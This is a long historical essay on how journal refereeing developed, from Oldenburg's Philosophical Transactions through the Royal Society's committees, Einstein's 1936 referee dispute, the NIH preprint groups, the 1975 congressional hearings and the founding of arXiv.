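# How scientific validation institutions may adapt to machine-generated research

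## Refereeing as an option, 1665 to 1945

Refereeing means that outside experts assess a manuscript before an editor decides whether to print it. For most of the history of scientific journals the practice was optional, and the name "peer review" became common only in the 1970s. The popular account, however, begins in London in March 1665, when Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society (a club for the study of nature founded in 1660, now Britain's academy of science), started the periodical *Philosophical Transactions* and supposedly asked experts which papers deserved a place in it. Publicity for the Royal Society's journals credits the *Transactions* with establishing peer review, and a House of Commons committee wrote in 2011 that the practice had "always been regarded as crucial" to the reputation of research.

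The encyclopedia entry *Peer Review* (Baldwin, 2020) traces the story to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton. The article mainly analysed modern referees' decisions at the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, and became a founding work in the sociology of refereeing. But Zuckerman and Merton misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's seventeenth-century letters. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965*, point out that the two sociologists did write of a system that had "evolved". However, the article's narrative jumped from the early Royal Society to the twentieth century, and many later authors cited it as proof that peer review dates from 1665.

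### Oldenburg's periodical

Henry Oldenburg ran the *Philosophical Transactions* as a private business, according to *A History of Scientific Journals* (Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues, 2022), which draws on the Royal Society's archive. The Society paid him no salary, and he hoped the periodical would earn him a living. His booksellers first agreed to pay him £3 for each printed sheet, but in 1667 he complained that it had never brought him more than £40 a year. He collected letters from correspondents across Europe, translated and shortened them, and took material from printed books, rather than choosing among submissions. The first issue had 16 pages and contained ten items after its introduction. Five came wholly or partly from works already in print, including two taken without acknowledgement from a Parisian rival, the *Journal des Sçavans*. Only one came from the Society's own activities.

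In March 1665 the Society's governing Council ordered that each issue be licensed, "being first reviewed by some of the members of the same". This licensing was part of state censorship, although the wording resembles peer review. The Society's charter let it approve books for the press in order to keep out sedition and heresy. In practice the Council barely checked the issues. Fyfe and colleagues found three clear cases in Oldenburg's lifetime in which the Society gave orders about a particular item. It held back an account of a new ship design until the king had heard the results, delayed Robert Hooke's reply to Isaac Newton on colour out of courtesy to Newton, and ordered the printing of a paper by the Duke of Norfolk, a benefactor. None of these decisions was based on whether the science was sound. Oldenburg told readers in 1666 that it was "a meer mistake" to hold the Society responsible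 for the periodical.

### A committee in place of an editor, 1752

For 75 years after Oldenburg's death in 1677, the Society's secretaries edited the *Transactions* in a private capacity, though few readers realised this. John Hill, a botanist, actor and apothecary who had failed to win election as a fellow (member) of the Society, took advantage of the confusion. In 1751 he published a satirical review in which he blamed the Society for every weak paper since 1665, including a 1703 account of catching waterfowl in Ceylon by wading in up to the neck with a clay pot over one's head. When the editor, Cromwell Mortimer, died in January 1752, the Council took over the journal. Instead of naming a new editor, it decided that its own members would sit as a Committee of Papers and choose the contents by vote.

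A paper reached this committee only after a fellow had "communicated" it, which meant vouching for it, and it had been read at one of the Society's meetings. The committee met about every six weeks, heard a summary of each paper and voted by secret ballot, officially without discussion. The ballot left no record of who had opposed whom, which made it hard to blame any single member. The committee worked more to exclude weak papers than to pick the best. Around 1800 it printed between 65 and 75 per cent of the papers that the Society heard; the two archival histories give different figures.

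Acceptance also did not mean that the Society believed a paper. In a notice that it kept in the *Transactions* until the late 1950s, the Society said that it would never "give their opinion, as a body" on any subject, and that the certainty of the facts rested on the author's credibility. In later terms, the committee gave a modest editorial endorsement, a judgment that a paper deserved readers' attention. It expressly declined to offer technical validation, a check that the results were correct.

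The rules of 1752 also let the committee call in a fellow with special knowledge of a subject. The minute books record only five such referrals between 1780 and 1815, although Moxham and Fyfe think fellows may have given many more opinions orally.

### Whewell's reports and the turn to secrecy

By 1830 the committee itself had critics inside the Society, and two of them, the mathematician Charles Babbage and the physician Augustus Granville, published attacks on it. Fyfe explains in a 2020 essay for the Society's website that critics complained that science had become too specialised for any one committee, and that its members were voting on summaries of papers that some of them could not have understood in full.

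In 1831 William Whewell, the Cambridge polymath who coined the word "scientist", proposed as a remedy that the Society send each paper to two fellows, who would write a signed report to be printed in its new periodical, the *Proceedings*. He took the idea from Paris, where essays evaluating papers from the Académie des Sciences appeared in print. *In referees we trust?* (Baldwin, 2017) stresses that Whewell wanted the reports to provide lively scientific discussion and copy for the *Proceedings*. He was asking for public commentary on good work, and keeping bad work out was a secondary aim at most.

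The plan ran into trouble with the first paper. Whewell and his fellow referee, the mathematician John Lubbock, disagreed so sharply about its claims that they struggled to write a report both could sign. The Society continued for a time, and in November 1832 its president, the Duke of Sussex, announced that the *Transactions* would accept a paper only after a written report on its fitness. He praised the French reports as often more valuable than the papers they discussed. But politeness meant that the Society could publish only enthusiastic reports, so work on mediocre papers produced nothing it could print. Within a year it had stopped requiring joint reports and publishing them. Referees now reported separately and in confidence. They knew the author's name, but authors did not learn who had judged them, an arrangement the sciences still mostly follow.

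So the confidential referee's report began as a remnant of a failed scheme for open debate. The secrecy soon drew complaints. In 1871 one rejected author railed against "secret judgements", though he knew that his judges were fellows and he had heard the gist of their objections. George Gabriel Stokes, the physicist who ran the system as secretary from 1854 to 1885, often passed on referees' suggestions in his own letters, so authors got some benefit from the reports without seeing them.

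### What the referees judged

Early referees had no written criteria, and their reports ran from a single sentence to twenty pages. They asked whether a paper was new, whether it was important, and very often whether it was too long. They could check a mathematical proof, but they could do little more than read an account of an experiment. Michael Faraday, reporting on a paper in 1831, said that he would need to do his own experiments to be satisfied, and that nobody should expect this of him. The anatomist Richard Owen once examined most of an author's specimens, but Fyfe and colleagues treat this as unusual.

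The Society also used referees selectively. Between 1832 and 1848 the *Transactions* printed 386 papers in full, but the surviving reports cover only about 230 papers, including some that the Society rejected. Some reports have probably been lost, but many papers must have been printed without a referee's report. The *Proceedings*, which carried summaries and later short articles, hardly used referees at all in the nineteenth century.

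This division of labour is the best evidence that the Society wanted referees to help ration an expensive and prestigious form of publication. A *Transactions* paper was long, well illustrated and expensive to publish. From 1840, a fellow who published one also qualified for a discount on the life membership fee, which a paper in the *Proceedings* did not earn. In 1852 the treasurer, worried by the cost of publishing, wrote that the Society should consider its "pecuniary means" as well as the merit of papers when choosing them. The Society meanwhile kept its notice disclaiming responsibility for the facts.

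Societies that used refereeing to protect their reputations could reject valuable work. In 1845 referees turned down a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases. It stayed in the archive until Lord Rayleigh, then secretary, had it printed in 1892. Rayleigh concluded that learned societies are reluctant to print "matter of uncertain value", and that an unknown author with a speculative idea might do better to publish elsewhere. Trusted referees could also block their rivals' work. In 1852 Thomas Henry Huxley, who expected Owen to disparage his paper on molluscs, manoeuvred successfully to keep Owen from refereeing it.

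### Journals that did without

Other British learned societies, including the Geological, Astronomical, Geographical and Chemical societies, adopted refereeing during the nineteenth century. Like the Royal Society, they had a corporate reputation to protect, and they had members who felt some duty to referee unpaid. Journals run by independent editors had no such reputation to protect and no members to call on. The *Philosophical Magazine* and *Nature* (which made refereeing standard only in 1973) left decisions to their editors, who had an issue to fill every month or every week and were usually looking for material.

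The practice was even rarer on the continent. When the Paris Académie founded its *Comptes rendus* in 1835, it chose not to wait for reports because it wanted to publish quickly. In Germany, powerful editors ran the main journals. The *Annalen der Physik*, which published Albert Einstein's 1905 papers, rejected no more than five or ten per cent of submissions, according to historians cited in *Einstein Versus the Physical Review* (Kennefick 2005). Max Planck, one of its editors, thought it better to risk being too gentle than to risk suppressing strange opinions.

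None of this hurt the standing of these journals. Baldwin calls the choice essentially logistical, and the list of journals that did without referees supports this. Even at the Royal Society, on Moxham and Fyfe's reading of the archive, referees concerned themselves only intermittently with anything like the reliability of research. Towards 1900 the physiologist Michael Foster complained of "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science", and Baldwin finds that scientists in these years began to see the referee as a guardian of the literature as a whole. But referees could hardly guard the whole literature when an author could take a paper to a respected journal that had none.

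### A century of growing submissions

The Royal Society logged every manuscript in handwritten ledgers, so historians can measure how its refereeing system coped with growth. *Managing the Growth of Peer Review at the Royal Society Journals, 1865-1965* (Fyfe, Squazzoni and colleagues, 2020) uses transcribed five-year samples covering that century. The samples include 6,665 submissions, 3,716 authors and 1,015 referees. The *Transactions* published about 12 per cent of the manuscripts and the *Proceedings* 78 per cent; the remaining 10 per cent were not published.

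Submissions rose roughly fourfold between 1865 and 1935, or about 2 per cent a year, then levelled off into the 1960s apart from a dip during the war. Most of the increase after 1890 came from outsiders, whose submissions grew fivefold. Nearly all the referees were fellows, whose number fell from 650 in the 1860s to around 450 in the 1930s.

The Society also sent a larger share of the papers it received to referees. In the late nineteenth century, papers for the *Transactions* typically went to two referees and papers for the *Proceedings* to none. The *Transactions* kept to two throughout the period, while the norm for the *Proceedings* rose to one between about 1900 and 1930. Desk rejection, in which an editor rejects a paper without consulting referees, also became rarer. The Victorian secretaries had often persuaded authors to withdraw weak papers without asking a referee, whereas their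 successors usually consulted at least one first.

| Measure | Late nineteenth century | Twentieth century |
|---|---|---|
| Referees' reports per year | about 100 | about 400 (1930s) |
| Fellows who refereed in a year | about 50 | about 140 (1930s) |
| Share of all fellows who refereed | about 8% (1880s) | about 30% (1930s) |
| Average reports per referee per year | about 1.5 | about 2.5 |
| Share of reports by the busiest fifth of referees | about 37% | about 50% (mid-century) |
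| Reports per year by the busiest individuals | 8 or 9 | more than 16 (mid-century) |

The number of submissions per referee nonetheless stayed fairly stable, which Fyfe and colleagues attribute to the wider pool. In the 1860s and 1870s Stokes had picked referees largely from among people he knew. After 1896 new committees for the separate disciplines helped the secretaries find referees, and nearly three times as many fellows took part each year. Fellows also had to vouch for papers before submission, which reduced the load by keeping out most of the hopeless ones. A *Proceedings* paper ordinarily needed at most one referee, and the secretary and a committee chairman could approve a short one without any. The pressure eased after the mid-1930s, because the post-war expansion of science went largely to newer, faster and more specialised journals.

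Calling the workload "stable" is generous. By the study's own round figures, submissions grew fourfold up to the 1930s while the number of active referees grew a little less than threefold, and reports per referee rose by about two-thirds. The work was also unevenly spread. Most fellows who refereed wrote one report a year, while the average for the busiest fifth rose from 3.1 reports in 1865 to 6.5 in 1965. N. K. Adam, a fellow, protested in 1950 that more heavy refereeing would mean "goodbye to any chance of doing real scientific work myself".

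It is less clear why the secretaries did not spread the work further, since even at the peak about 70 per cent of fellows wrote no reports. The archive holds little on how secretaries chose referees. Some fellows were too old, too busy or too far away. Fyfe and colleagues suggest that fellows also became less motivated, because in the 1860s they were mostly judging one another's papers for the benefit of their own society, but by the 1930s they were mostly judging strangers. The Society resolved the problem only in 1968, when it allowed the secretaries to look for referees outside the fellowship.

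### The printing bill

Although the Society received many more papers, the unpublished share stayed between 8.5 and 13.5 per cent for the whole century. More submissions therefore meant more printing, and by the 1890s the Society could not easily pay for it.

In 1894 the treasurer, John Evans, warned the Council that the cost of publishing was rising fast. He asked for limits on the length of papers and the price of their illustrations, and for closer scrutiny before the Society agreed to publish. He also wanted referees to examine every paper by an outsider, including those meant for the *Proceedings*. The Council refused this last request but did set limits, with loopholes. Authors routinely broke the 40-page limit in the *Transactions*, and the committee sometimes approved papers of more than a hundred pages. The Society enforced the 24-page limit in the *Proceedings* more firmly, and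 accepted lighter scrutiny there because less money was at stake.

The government began a grant towards the publications in 1895, which helped, as did changes in procedure. The Society stopped reading every paper aloud at its meetings, and the committees of 1896 took over the first sorting of submissions. In new instructions, the Society asked referees whether the author could shorten the paper or use fewer pictures, "with a view to economy". From 1896 the Committee of Papers considered cost estimates alongside the referees' reports. From 1907 the referees received the estimates too, but no guidance on how to weigh cost against scientific merit.

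Some fellows thought the Society should use referees less. Henry Armstrong, a chemist and vice-president, argued in 1902 that it should appoint an editor and keep referees for papers that already looked weak. He called the old plan of two referees "an anachronism in the majority of cases". Good referees were hard to find, he wrote, many felt they were wasting their time, and their names leaked out and caused ill feeling. Refereeing also caused delays, which he did not mention. Fyfe (2020) calculates in *Distributed Editorship* that in the 1890s decisions on *Proceedings* papers, most of which were not refereed, took 35 to 40 days on average, against 80 to 110 days for the *Transactions*. The comparison is rough because *Transactions* papers were also longer, but the single manuscript did have to travel by post to each referee in turn. The Society went on to use referees more, and it did not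 appoint editors of the kind Armstrong wanted until the late 1980s.

### Einstein and the *Physical Review*

American societies adopted refereeing in the early twentieth century, again without applying it to every paper. Editors at the American Physical Society's *Physical Review* consulted referees mostly about papers they doubted. Referees wrote informally because they knew the editor would paraphrase their reports. Howard Percy Robertson, a cosmologist and frequent referee, once suggested that a paper would improve "if it were written in invisible ink". Baldwin reports that the journal introduced a standard questionnaire for referees only in 1935 and made refereeing all papers official policy only in the 1960s.

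Einstein, who had moved from Germany to Princeton in 1933, encountered this system in 1936. He and his assistant Nathan Rosen had looked for an exact description of plane gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that his theory of general relativity seemed to predict. Every solution they tried contained a singularity, a place where the quantities in the equations break down, so they concluded that such waves could not exist. But the singularity came from their coordinates, much as longitude breaks down at the North Pole even though nothing is wrong with the Earth there.

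Kennefick used letters and the journal's logbook to reconstruct what followed. The manuscript arrived on 1 June, but the editor, John Tate, did not send it to Robertson until 6 July. Robertson replied within two weeks with ten pages of criticism, noting among other things that a change to cylindrical coordinates would remove the difficulty. On 23 July Tate forwarded the comments and asked mildly for a response. Einstein answered on 27 July that he and Rosen "had not authorized you to show it to specialists before it is printed". He saw no reason to address the comments, which he called erroneous, and withdrew the paper.

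Einstein had reason to be surprised that the *Physical Review* sent his 1936 paper to a referee. The journal's logbook names no referee for either of his two previous papers there with Rosen. The journal sent one of them, the 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky that challenged quantum mechanics, for publication the day after it arrived. In Berlin, as a member of the Prussian Academy, he had published in its proceedings without question, although he reviewed other people's submissions and often called them worthless. The 1936 paper may have been his only real encounter with an anonymous referee.

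The referee was right, but Einstein sent the paper uncorrected to the *Journal of the Franklin Institute* in Philadelphia, which accepted it. That autumn Robertson, back in Princeton, befriended Einstein's new assistant, Leopold Infeld, went through the argument with him and found a mistake. Einstein said he had just found an error in his own version too. Robertson then pointed out the change of coordinates from his referee report, this time as a colleague, and Einstein rewrote the paper in proof. It appeared in early 1937 with its conclusion reversed, as a description of cylindrical gravitational waves.

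Blume (2006) points out in *Expanding the record on Einstein and peer review* that Einstein added a printed note thanking Robertson for "friendly assistance in the clarification of the original error". Blume thinks Robertson probably never admitted to being the referee. Einstein published no further research articles in the *Physical Review*, though he sent several pieces to *Reviews of Modern Physics*, which Tate also edited.

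## How refereeing became a requirement, 1945 to 1990

At the end of the Second World War, an editor could still accept a paper on personal judgment alone without harming the journal's reputation. By the 1990s, few journals or funding bodies anywhere relied on personal judgment alone. *Nature*, a commercial weekly edited in London and already one of the world's leading journals, was among those that changed late.

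Jack Brimble, a botanist, and A. J. V. Gale edited *Nature* together from 1939, and Brimble later ran it alone. They consulted referees about some papers, but often printed a paper without asking anyone else if a scientist they trusted had written or recommended it. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA was published this way. Philip Campbell, a later editor, recalled in a passage reproduced in *Publishing on the recommendations of the head of the authors' lab* that the journal acted on the word of Lawrence Bragg, who headed their laboratory, and of John Randall. The Royal Society sent the pair's longer 1954 paper to the crystallographer Dorothy Hodgkin as a referee. The Royal Society's *Peer to peer* (2024) quotes her advice to paint out the reflection of some chairs in a photograph, which Watson and Crick seem to have followed.

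John Maddox, a physicist and science journalist, succeeded Brimble in 1966, after telling Time that he planned no changes. He inherited a backlog of manuscripts. The James G. Martin Center's *How Is Science Judged?* repeats a rumour that he cleared the backlog by making every decision himself, and adds that he later set up a more conventional system of reviewers.

Accounts differ on when *Nature* adopted refereeing. Campbell credits Maddox, and the Society for Political Methodology's *The Multiple Routes to Credibility* gives the year as 1967. Baldwin, who wrote a history of the journal, found that it printed some papers without review until 1973. These accounts are compatible if Maddox made refereeing usual but kept the freedom to skip it. David Davies, a geophysicist who became editor in 1973, required outside review for every paper. Exempting trusted authors makes sense to an editor who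 knows most of the leading people in a field, but it can look like favouritism to everyone else, and Davies seems to have wanted to protect the journal from that suspicion.

Baldwin told The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that she first thought *Nature* was unusual, but then found that many commercial journals did not consult referees on every paper until well into the 1970s or even the 1980s. Specialist journals could be late too. Editors of the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* had shown some papers to senior colleagues since at least the 1950s, but its board did not approve a list of "consultant editors" whose sole job was to assess manuscripts until July 1972. The journal's centenary history, *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research*, dates the start of peer review at the medical weekly *The Lancet* to 1976.

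### More papers than editors could handle

Some American editors had turned to referees earlier, usually because they had too much to read. At the weekly *Science*, the editorial board did all the refereeing itself until the 1950s. Baldwin quotes minutes from June 1955 in which members complained that judging hundreds of technical papers was "neither the best use of their time nor pleasant, satisfying work". They agreed to send papers to outside experts. Alexander Gutman, editor of the *American Journal of Medicine* from its founding in 1946, made nearly all decisions alone so that he could give authors quick answers, but by the 1960s he could not keep up with the submissions.

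Editors had to deal with unfamiliar authors as well as large numbers of papers. According to a recollection quoted by the Society for Political Methodology, *Public Opinion Quarterly* began refereeing when many articles arrived from people "outside the old network", whose abilities its editor did not know. An editor who does not know an author's abilities has to judge the paper itself, and may not be able to do so in a specialised field.

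Publishers meanwhile added journals quickly. Pergamon Press, the British businessman Robert Maxwell's company, grew from 40 journals in 1959 to 150 in 1965 (Cobb, 2017, *The prehistory of biology preprints*). Scientists still complained that publication was slow, and some tried to bypass the journals.

### Preprints by post

In 1961 Errett Albritton, an administrator at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, set up the first Information Exchange Group with the biochemists David Green and Philip Handler. Members mailed papers, comments and protests to the NIH, where staff photographed the pages and sent printed copies to everyone in the group. Nobody reviewed or edited these "memos". Members agreed to treat each one as a personal communication and to credit its author if a question of priority arose.

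The first group had 32 members, who all studied how cells store and release energy. Heenan and Weeks (1971), in *Informal Communication Among Scientists*, count seven groups by the end of the scheme in February 1967, with 3,663 members in 46 countries and 2,561 memos. Most memos were preprints, papers circulated before journal publication. About 90 per cent of those in the first group later appeared in a journal. Crick told Albritton in 1961 that the idea filled him with horror, but later circulated his "wobble hypothesis" about the genetic code through the group for molecular biology.

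Volume soon became a problem for the scheme too. Members of the molecular biology group received about 15 memos a week. Members across all the groups estimated that they read about 40 per cent of memos completely or in large part, and only the titles of more than a quarter. The NIH office fell up to two months behind, which was roughly the delay at *Science*. Each copy cost the NIH up to 50 cents, and the projected annual bill passed $400,000.

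It is hard to say how much the memos helped research. Cobb reports that 94 per cent of survey respondents said a memo had usefully influenced a research decision, which matches 456 of the 483 people who answered that question. But 1,077 members returned the questionnaire, so about 42 per cent of them reported this benefit. Heenan and Weeks also criticise the question, which left no room for a negative answer and relied on people remembering individual memos.

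Journals attacked the scheme in 1966. In April the American Association of Immunologists, which published its own journal, voted 56 to 39 to stop printing papers that had gone through the immunology group. Its members called the memos complete publications that might "ultimately supersede" journals. *Nature* ran hostile editorials that summer, criticizing preprints for faults including their "uneven quality, and lack of considered judgment". At the time, *Nature* still printed some papers without refereeing. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, wrote that some scientists wanted to avoid "a discipline essential to the integrity of science".

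A meeting of biochemistry editors in Vienna that September decided the matter. Cobb counts 13 journals at the meeting. Heenan and Weeks name five principal ones whose editors agreed to propose a ban to their boards. Under the ban, journals would refuse any paper that had circulated through the groups, and would not let authors circulate papers that a journal had already accepted. In November the NIH announced that it would close the scheme, saying that the experiment had proved workable and had outgrown its facilities.

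Green thought the editors were really afraid for their journals' prestige, not just concerned about the reasons they gave, which included copyright and the lack of review. The immunologists' resolution supports his view, since it openly mentions the threat to journals. But in January 1966 Albritton had asked 39 members who were also journal editors whether the groups posed a problem, and most said no, including John Edsall of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, whose journal joined the ban eight months later. The groups' rapid growth may have changed some editors' minds in between. The ban was probably enough to end the scheme, because few biochemists could do without the main journals. Even without the ban, the NIH would have had to find more money or limit membership.

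Physicists had a cheaper plan, a Physics Information Exchange that would send each participating library one copy of each preprint. Simon Pasternack, the editor of the *Physical Review*, opposed it, and it ran only for a trial year, mainly as a list of new titles. In January 1969 a successor called Preprints in Particles and Fields opened at a Stanford laboratory, and it had about 1,600 subscribers within a year. Physicists continued to use both preprints and refereed journals, whereas biology journals had made authors choose between the two.

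### The Ingelfinger rule

In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, similarly announced that the journal would not accept a paper whose findings had already appeared elsewhere, including in the press. *The scientific journal, beyond experts* traces the rule to an incident in which the newspaper *Medical World News* printed a report that Ingelfinger had scheduled for publication. He then refused to publish it and drew criticism. Cobb connects the rule with the campaign against preprints, a campaign the journal had supported in an editorial two years before. Both accounts can be right, because a news story and a circulated preprint each kept the journal from publishing the findings first.

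Many other medical journals adopted the rule. Altman (1996), in *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review*, describes the dispute that followed. Critics said the rule held back information, and supporters replied that findings released before refereeing might be inaccurate. This defence used refereeing to justify a policy that also protected a journal's claim to new material. Leopold, Haddad and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research, The Bone & Joint Journal*, still cited the rule when four orthopaedic journals refused clinical papers already posted as preprints.

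### Congress and the grants

In these disputes, editors used refereeing to defend their journals, but that does not explain why scientists in general came to regard unrefereed work as illegitimate. Baldwin proposed an explanation in a 2018 article in the history journal *Isis* and developed it in her book *In Referees We Trust?* (2026). In her account, the crucial argument was about grants, and journals adopted its conclusion.

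The move toward required refereeing began with public money. By 1953 American government spending on science was about 25 times its prewar level, according to Baldwin's 2017 essay in Physics Today; in her encyclopedia entry, the same increase is from 1948. Two agencies distributed much of the money for academic research. The NIH relied on "study sections", small panels of experts affiliated with it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950, mailed proposals to outside scientists or brought panels to Washington. Officials at both agencies made the final decision, and applicants saw only a short summary of the reasons.

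Support for this spending then weakened. In 1966 a Defense Department study, Project Hindsight, concluded that the department's basic research had done little for its goals, such as new weapons. After the 1973 oil crisis the economy stalled, and members of Congress looked for savings. In March 1975 Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, began giving a monthly "Golden Fleece" award for the worst use of taxpayers' money. The first two went to NSF projects, one on why people are attracted to each other and one on why humans, rats and monkeys clench their jaws under stress. Representative Robert Bauman went further and proposed that Congress approve each NSF grant (Baldwin 2014, *Golden Fleece 2.0?*).

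Representative John Conlan, an Arizona Republican, attacked the NSF's review process. He asked why the agency had funded a school social science course that critics accused of promoting moral relativism, and he demanded the referees' full reports and names. The NSF's director, Guyford Stever, refused, saying that referees had written under an implied promise of confidentiality. Conlan said that the process let officials ignore the reports and choose what they liked.

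A House subcommittee held six days of hearings on expert review of grant proposals in July 1975. Scientists and public servants testified that such review was "an indispensable component" of funding decisions and part of the scientific method. They argued that only scientists could tell good proposals from bad ones, and that a grant system that bypassed scientists would corrupt science. Baldwin interprets expert review as a way to divide control, in which legislators got a procedure they could inspect and scientists kept the decisions out of politicians' hands.

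Proxmire was the main dissenter. He called peer review "incestuous" because the same established researchers won the grants, refereed the proposals and edited the journals. He said reviewers would favour applicants with papers in refereed journals, and journals would favour authors with refereed grants. Few at the hearings agreed with him, but he described one way a standard for grants could have spread to journals.

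Conlan's criticism had more effect, although he did not get what he asked for. The NSF kept its referees anonymous, but from January 1976 it sent applicants the full text of their reports. It also created an audit office to make sure officials gave proper weight to both favourable and unfavourable opinions. Baldwin finds that the NIH also moved towards giving referees more say. Conlan had accused officials of ignoring referees, and the scientists had argued that referees were essential, so both sides could accept a reform that gave referees more power. The school course still lost almost all its funding.

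### A new name and a wider standard

In the 1960s, before journals adopted the term "peer review", people used it for the NIH's grant panels and for doctors' assessments of one another's work. As late as 1973, the physician Irvine Page listed its meanings in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and did not include the refereeing of journal articles. But *Referees and the publications crisis*, published in May of that year, already referred to "automatic peer review" at scholarly journals. Over the decade the term spread to refereeing of every kind.

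Baldwin thinks the change of name from "refereeing" to "peer review" mattered because a peer has to be a fellow expert, not just someone with good judgment, which ruled out members of Congress. The new term also gave journals and funding agencies a common vocabulary. American scientists increasingly regarded a journal without systematic peer review as unreliable, even if its editor was distinguished.

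Journals abroad felt this pressure because they wanted American authors and readers. In 1989 the editors of *The Lancet* objected that Americans expected "far too much" of peer review, and described their own reviewers as advisers who did not make the decisions. They still used more and more referees because they worried about losing Americans. Humanities journals also came to rely more on peer review in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

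### Other explanations

Baldwin's timing needs some care, because the hearings cannot have created the refereeing standard. In August 1972 *The Spectator*, a British political weekly, wrote that "all worthwhile research journals" used referees. This was not quite true, since *Nature* did not require refereeing until 1973, but it shows that the expectation had reached the general press in Britain three years before the hearings. The *Physical Review* had required refereeing in the 1960s, and Abelson had called such discipline essential to science in 1966. Baldwin's own wording is compatible with this earlier origin. The *Isis* article says that the public defence of peer review "both reinforced and spread" the belief, and in a 2024 talk Baldwin dated the change to the 1960s and 1970s together.

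The obvious rival explanation is the growth of science after the war. Before the political crisis, *Referees and the publications crisis* had already named this growth and the pressure of manuscripts as important reasons why peer review had become nearly universal at American journals. Baldwin accepts that growth made editors seek help, but objects that a heavy workload doesn't explain why other scientists would distrust an editor who managed without referees. *Biomedical publishing* combines the two explanations, giving the volume of highly specialised submissions as part of the reason and pressure for accountability as a key driver.

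*Emerging trends in peer review*, drawing on earlier work by Raymond Spier, cites the photocopier as another factor, because it made it easy to send a paper to several referees at once. The Royal Society had posted a single manuscript from one referee to the next, so copying removed a cause of delay. But the Society had refereed papers for more than a century without photocopiers. They made universal refereeing easier, which may help explain why editors gave in when they did, but they don't explain why people came to think less of journals that didn't use referees.

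The case that commercial publishers drove the spread of refereeing is weaker. *Peer review: the imprimatur of scientific publication* links standard procedures to the rise of an international publishing industry after the war. A new commercial title had no learned society behind it, and referees could lend it some authority. Yet *Nature* and *The Lancet*, both commercial, adopted refereeing later than many society journals. Commercial editors had traditionally avoided referees because they needed material quickly. Once they had a backlog, as *Nature* did by 1966, that reason mattered much less.

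Growth and specialisation probably best explain why editors began sending most papers to referees. The funding dispute better explains why refereeing became a test of legitimacy, and why that test spread to editors who did not want it. British journals also had photocopiers and rising submissions, but *The Lancet* changed its practice with American opinion in mind. This gives Baldwin only limited support, because the United States also had the largest research system and perhaps the greatest need for referees.

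### A requirement that came before the evidence

None of these causes involved a demonstration that refereeing works. *The effectiveness of journal peer review* (Fletcher and Fletcher, 2011) says that journals had justified their review practices "mainly by tradition and argument". The witnesses of 1975 spoke from conviction and experience. According to *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making*, organised research on the question began only in the following decade, when the *Journal of the American Medical Association* started a series of congresses on peer review. By then most scientists already expected a respectable journal to use peer review.

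Refereeing had thus come to certify publicly that a paper met a standard before journals had agreed on the standard. Into the 1980s, the extent and nature of review still varied widely among editors. "Peer-reviewed" could mean that experts had looked for errors, that they had found the work important, or that an editor had taken some advice. Readers could not tell which, because the reports were confidential.

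This history suggests that accuracy alone would not decide whether another system could replace refereeing, although it does not show that refereeing fails. Peer review was also an answer to the political question of who may judge publicly funded science, and Baldwin told The Scholarly Kitchen that people underrate the autonomy it gives scholars. A method that caught more errors might still not be accepted if it left funders with no one to hold accountable, or researchers with no control over the verdict.

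By the same logic, peer review could lose its standing for political reasons, even if nothing new were learned about its accuracy. In 2014 Representative Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, gained access to the confidential referee reports on fifty NSF grants. He said he would continue until the NSF funded only work in the national interest. In a 2026 talk to the American Physical Society, Baldwin described peer review as a global institution whose future in the United States was increasingly in doubt.

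## Online publishing and larger volumes, 1991 to 2022

When the NIH closed its Information Exchange Groups in 1967, each mailed copy of a preprint cost it up to 50 cents. Email later cut that cost to almost nothing. By 1989, according to Reyes-Galindo's sociological study *Automating the Horae* (2016), 150 to 180 high-energy physicists were sending one another full papers through an email list. The files were large for the computers of the day and could fill a physicist's disk during a trip.

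In August 1991 Paul Ginsparg, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, spent a couple of afternoons writing software to solve the problem. The software stored every paper in one place, emailed subscribers a daily digest and sent the full text only to those who asked for it. The server later became known as arXiv. Ginsparg (2011), in *It was twenty years ago today*, recalls expecting about 100 papers a year and planning to delete each one after three months. Physicists sent 400 in the first six months, and he kept them all.

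### Posting without refereeing

Ginsparg wanted arXiv to make access to new research fairer. Authors had been mailing photocopies of their papers to a few well-placed colleagues, so researchers at less prestigious institutions often saw new work late or not at all. He did not intend arXiv to certify papers, and at first it needed hardly any editorial control because few people outside universities were online.

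That changed as the public joined the internet. By its tenth anniversary, arXiv was screening email domains and asking for a recognised affiliation, according to Physics World's *web server celebrates a decade of hits*. In January 2004 it added an endorsement system, which it tightened in 2025 and 2026. Under the original rules, a newcomer to a subject area needed an established arXiv author to vouch for them, although arXiv usually waived this for people at known institutions. The endorser had to know the newcomer or look at the paper, but did not have to check that it was correct. The Royal Society had once asked fellows to "communicate" outsiders' papers in much the same way, but a fellow vouched for one paper at a time. An arXiv endorsement also covered the author's later papers in that area.

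arXiv then relies on volunteer moderators, who are working scientists. They usually look only at the title and abstract. As Reyes-Galindo describes it, they ask whether a competent journal editor would send the paper to referees, and reject it if the answer is no. So they do the part of an editor's job that ends in desk rejection and leave out the rest. If nobody flags a paper, the server posts it automatically. One moderator remembered rejecting between three and five papers in ten years, and across physics moderators rejected just under 1 per cent of submissions in the year to June 2015.

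In the mid-2010s arXiv handled 100,000 submissions a year with fewer than six full-time staff, and software did much of the sorting. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (Ginsparg, 2017) describes programs that check each new paper against the whole archive for reused text, and others that hold back unusual submissions for a person to examine.

Papers posted on arXiv receive light checks but no technical validation. Ginsparg doubts that these checks are anywhere near sufficient, and thinks that if preprints had come first, scientists would still have had to invent something like journals. Physicists have behaved as if they agree. More than 80 per cent of the high-energy physics papers posted between 2007 and 2014 also appeared in journals, and most of the others were items such as theses and lecture notes. One exception is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. He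 posted it only on arXiv, and was awarded the Fields Medal in 2006 after experts had accepted it.

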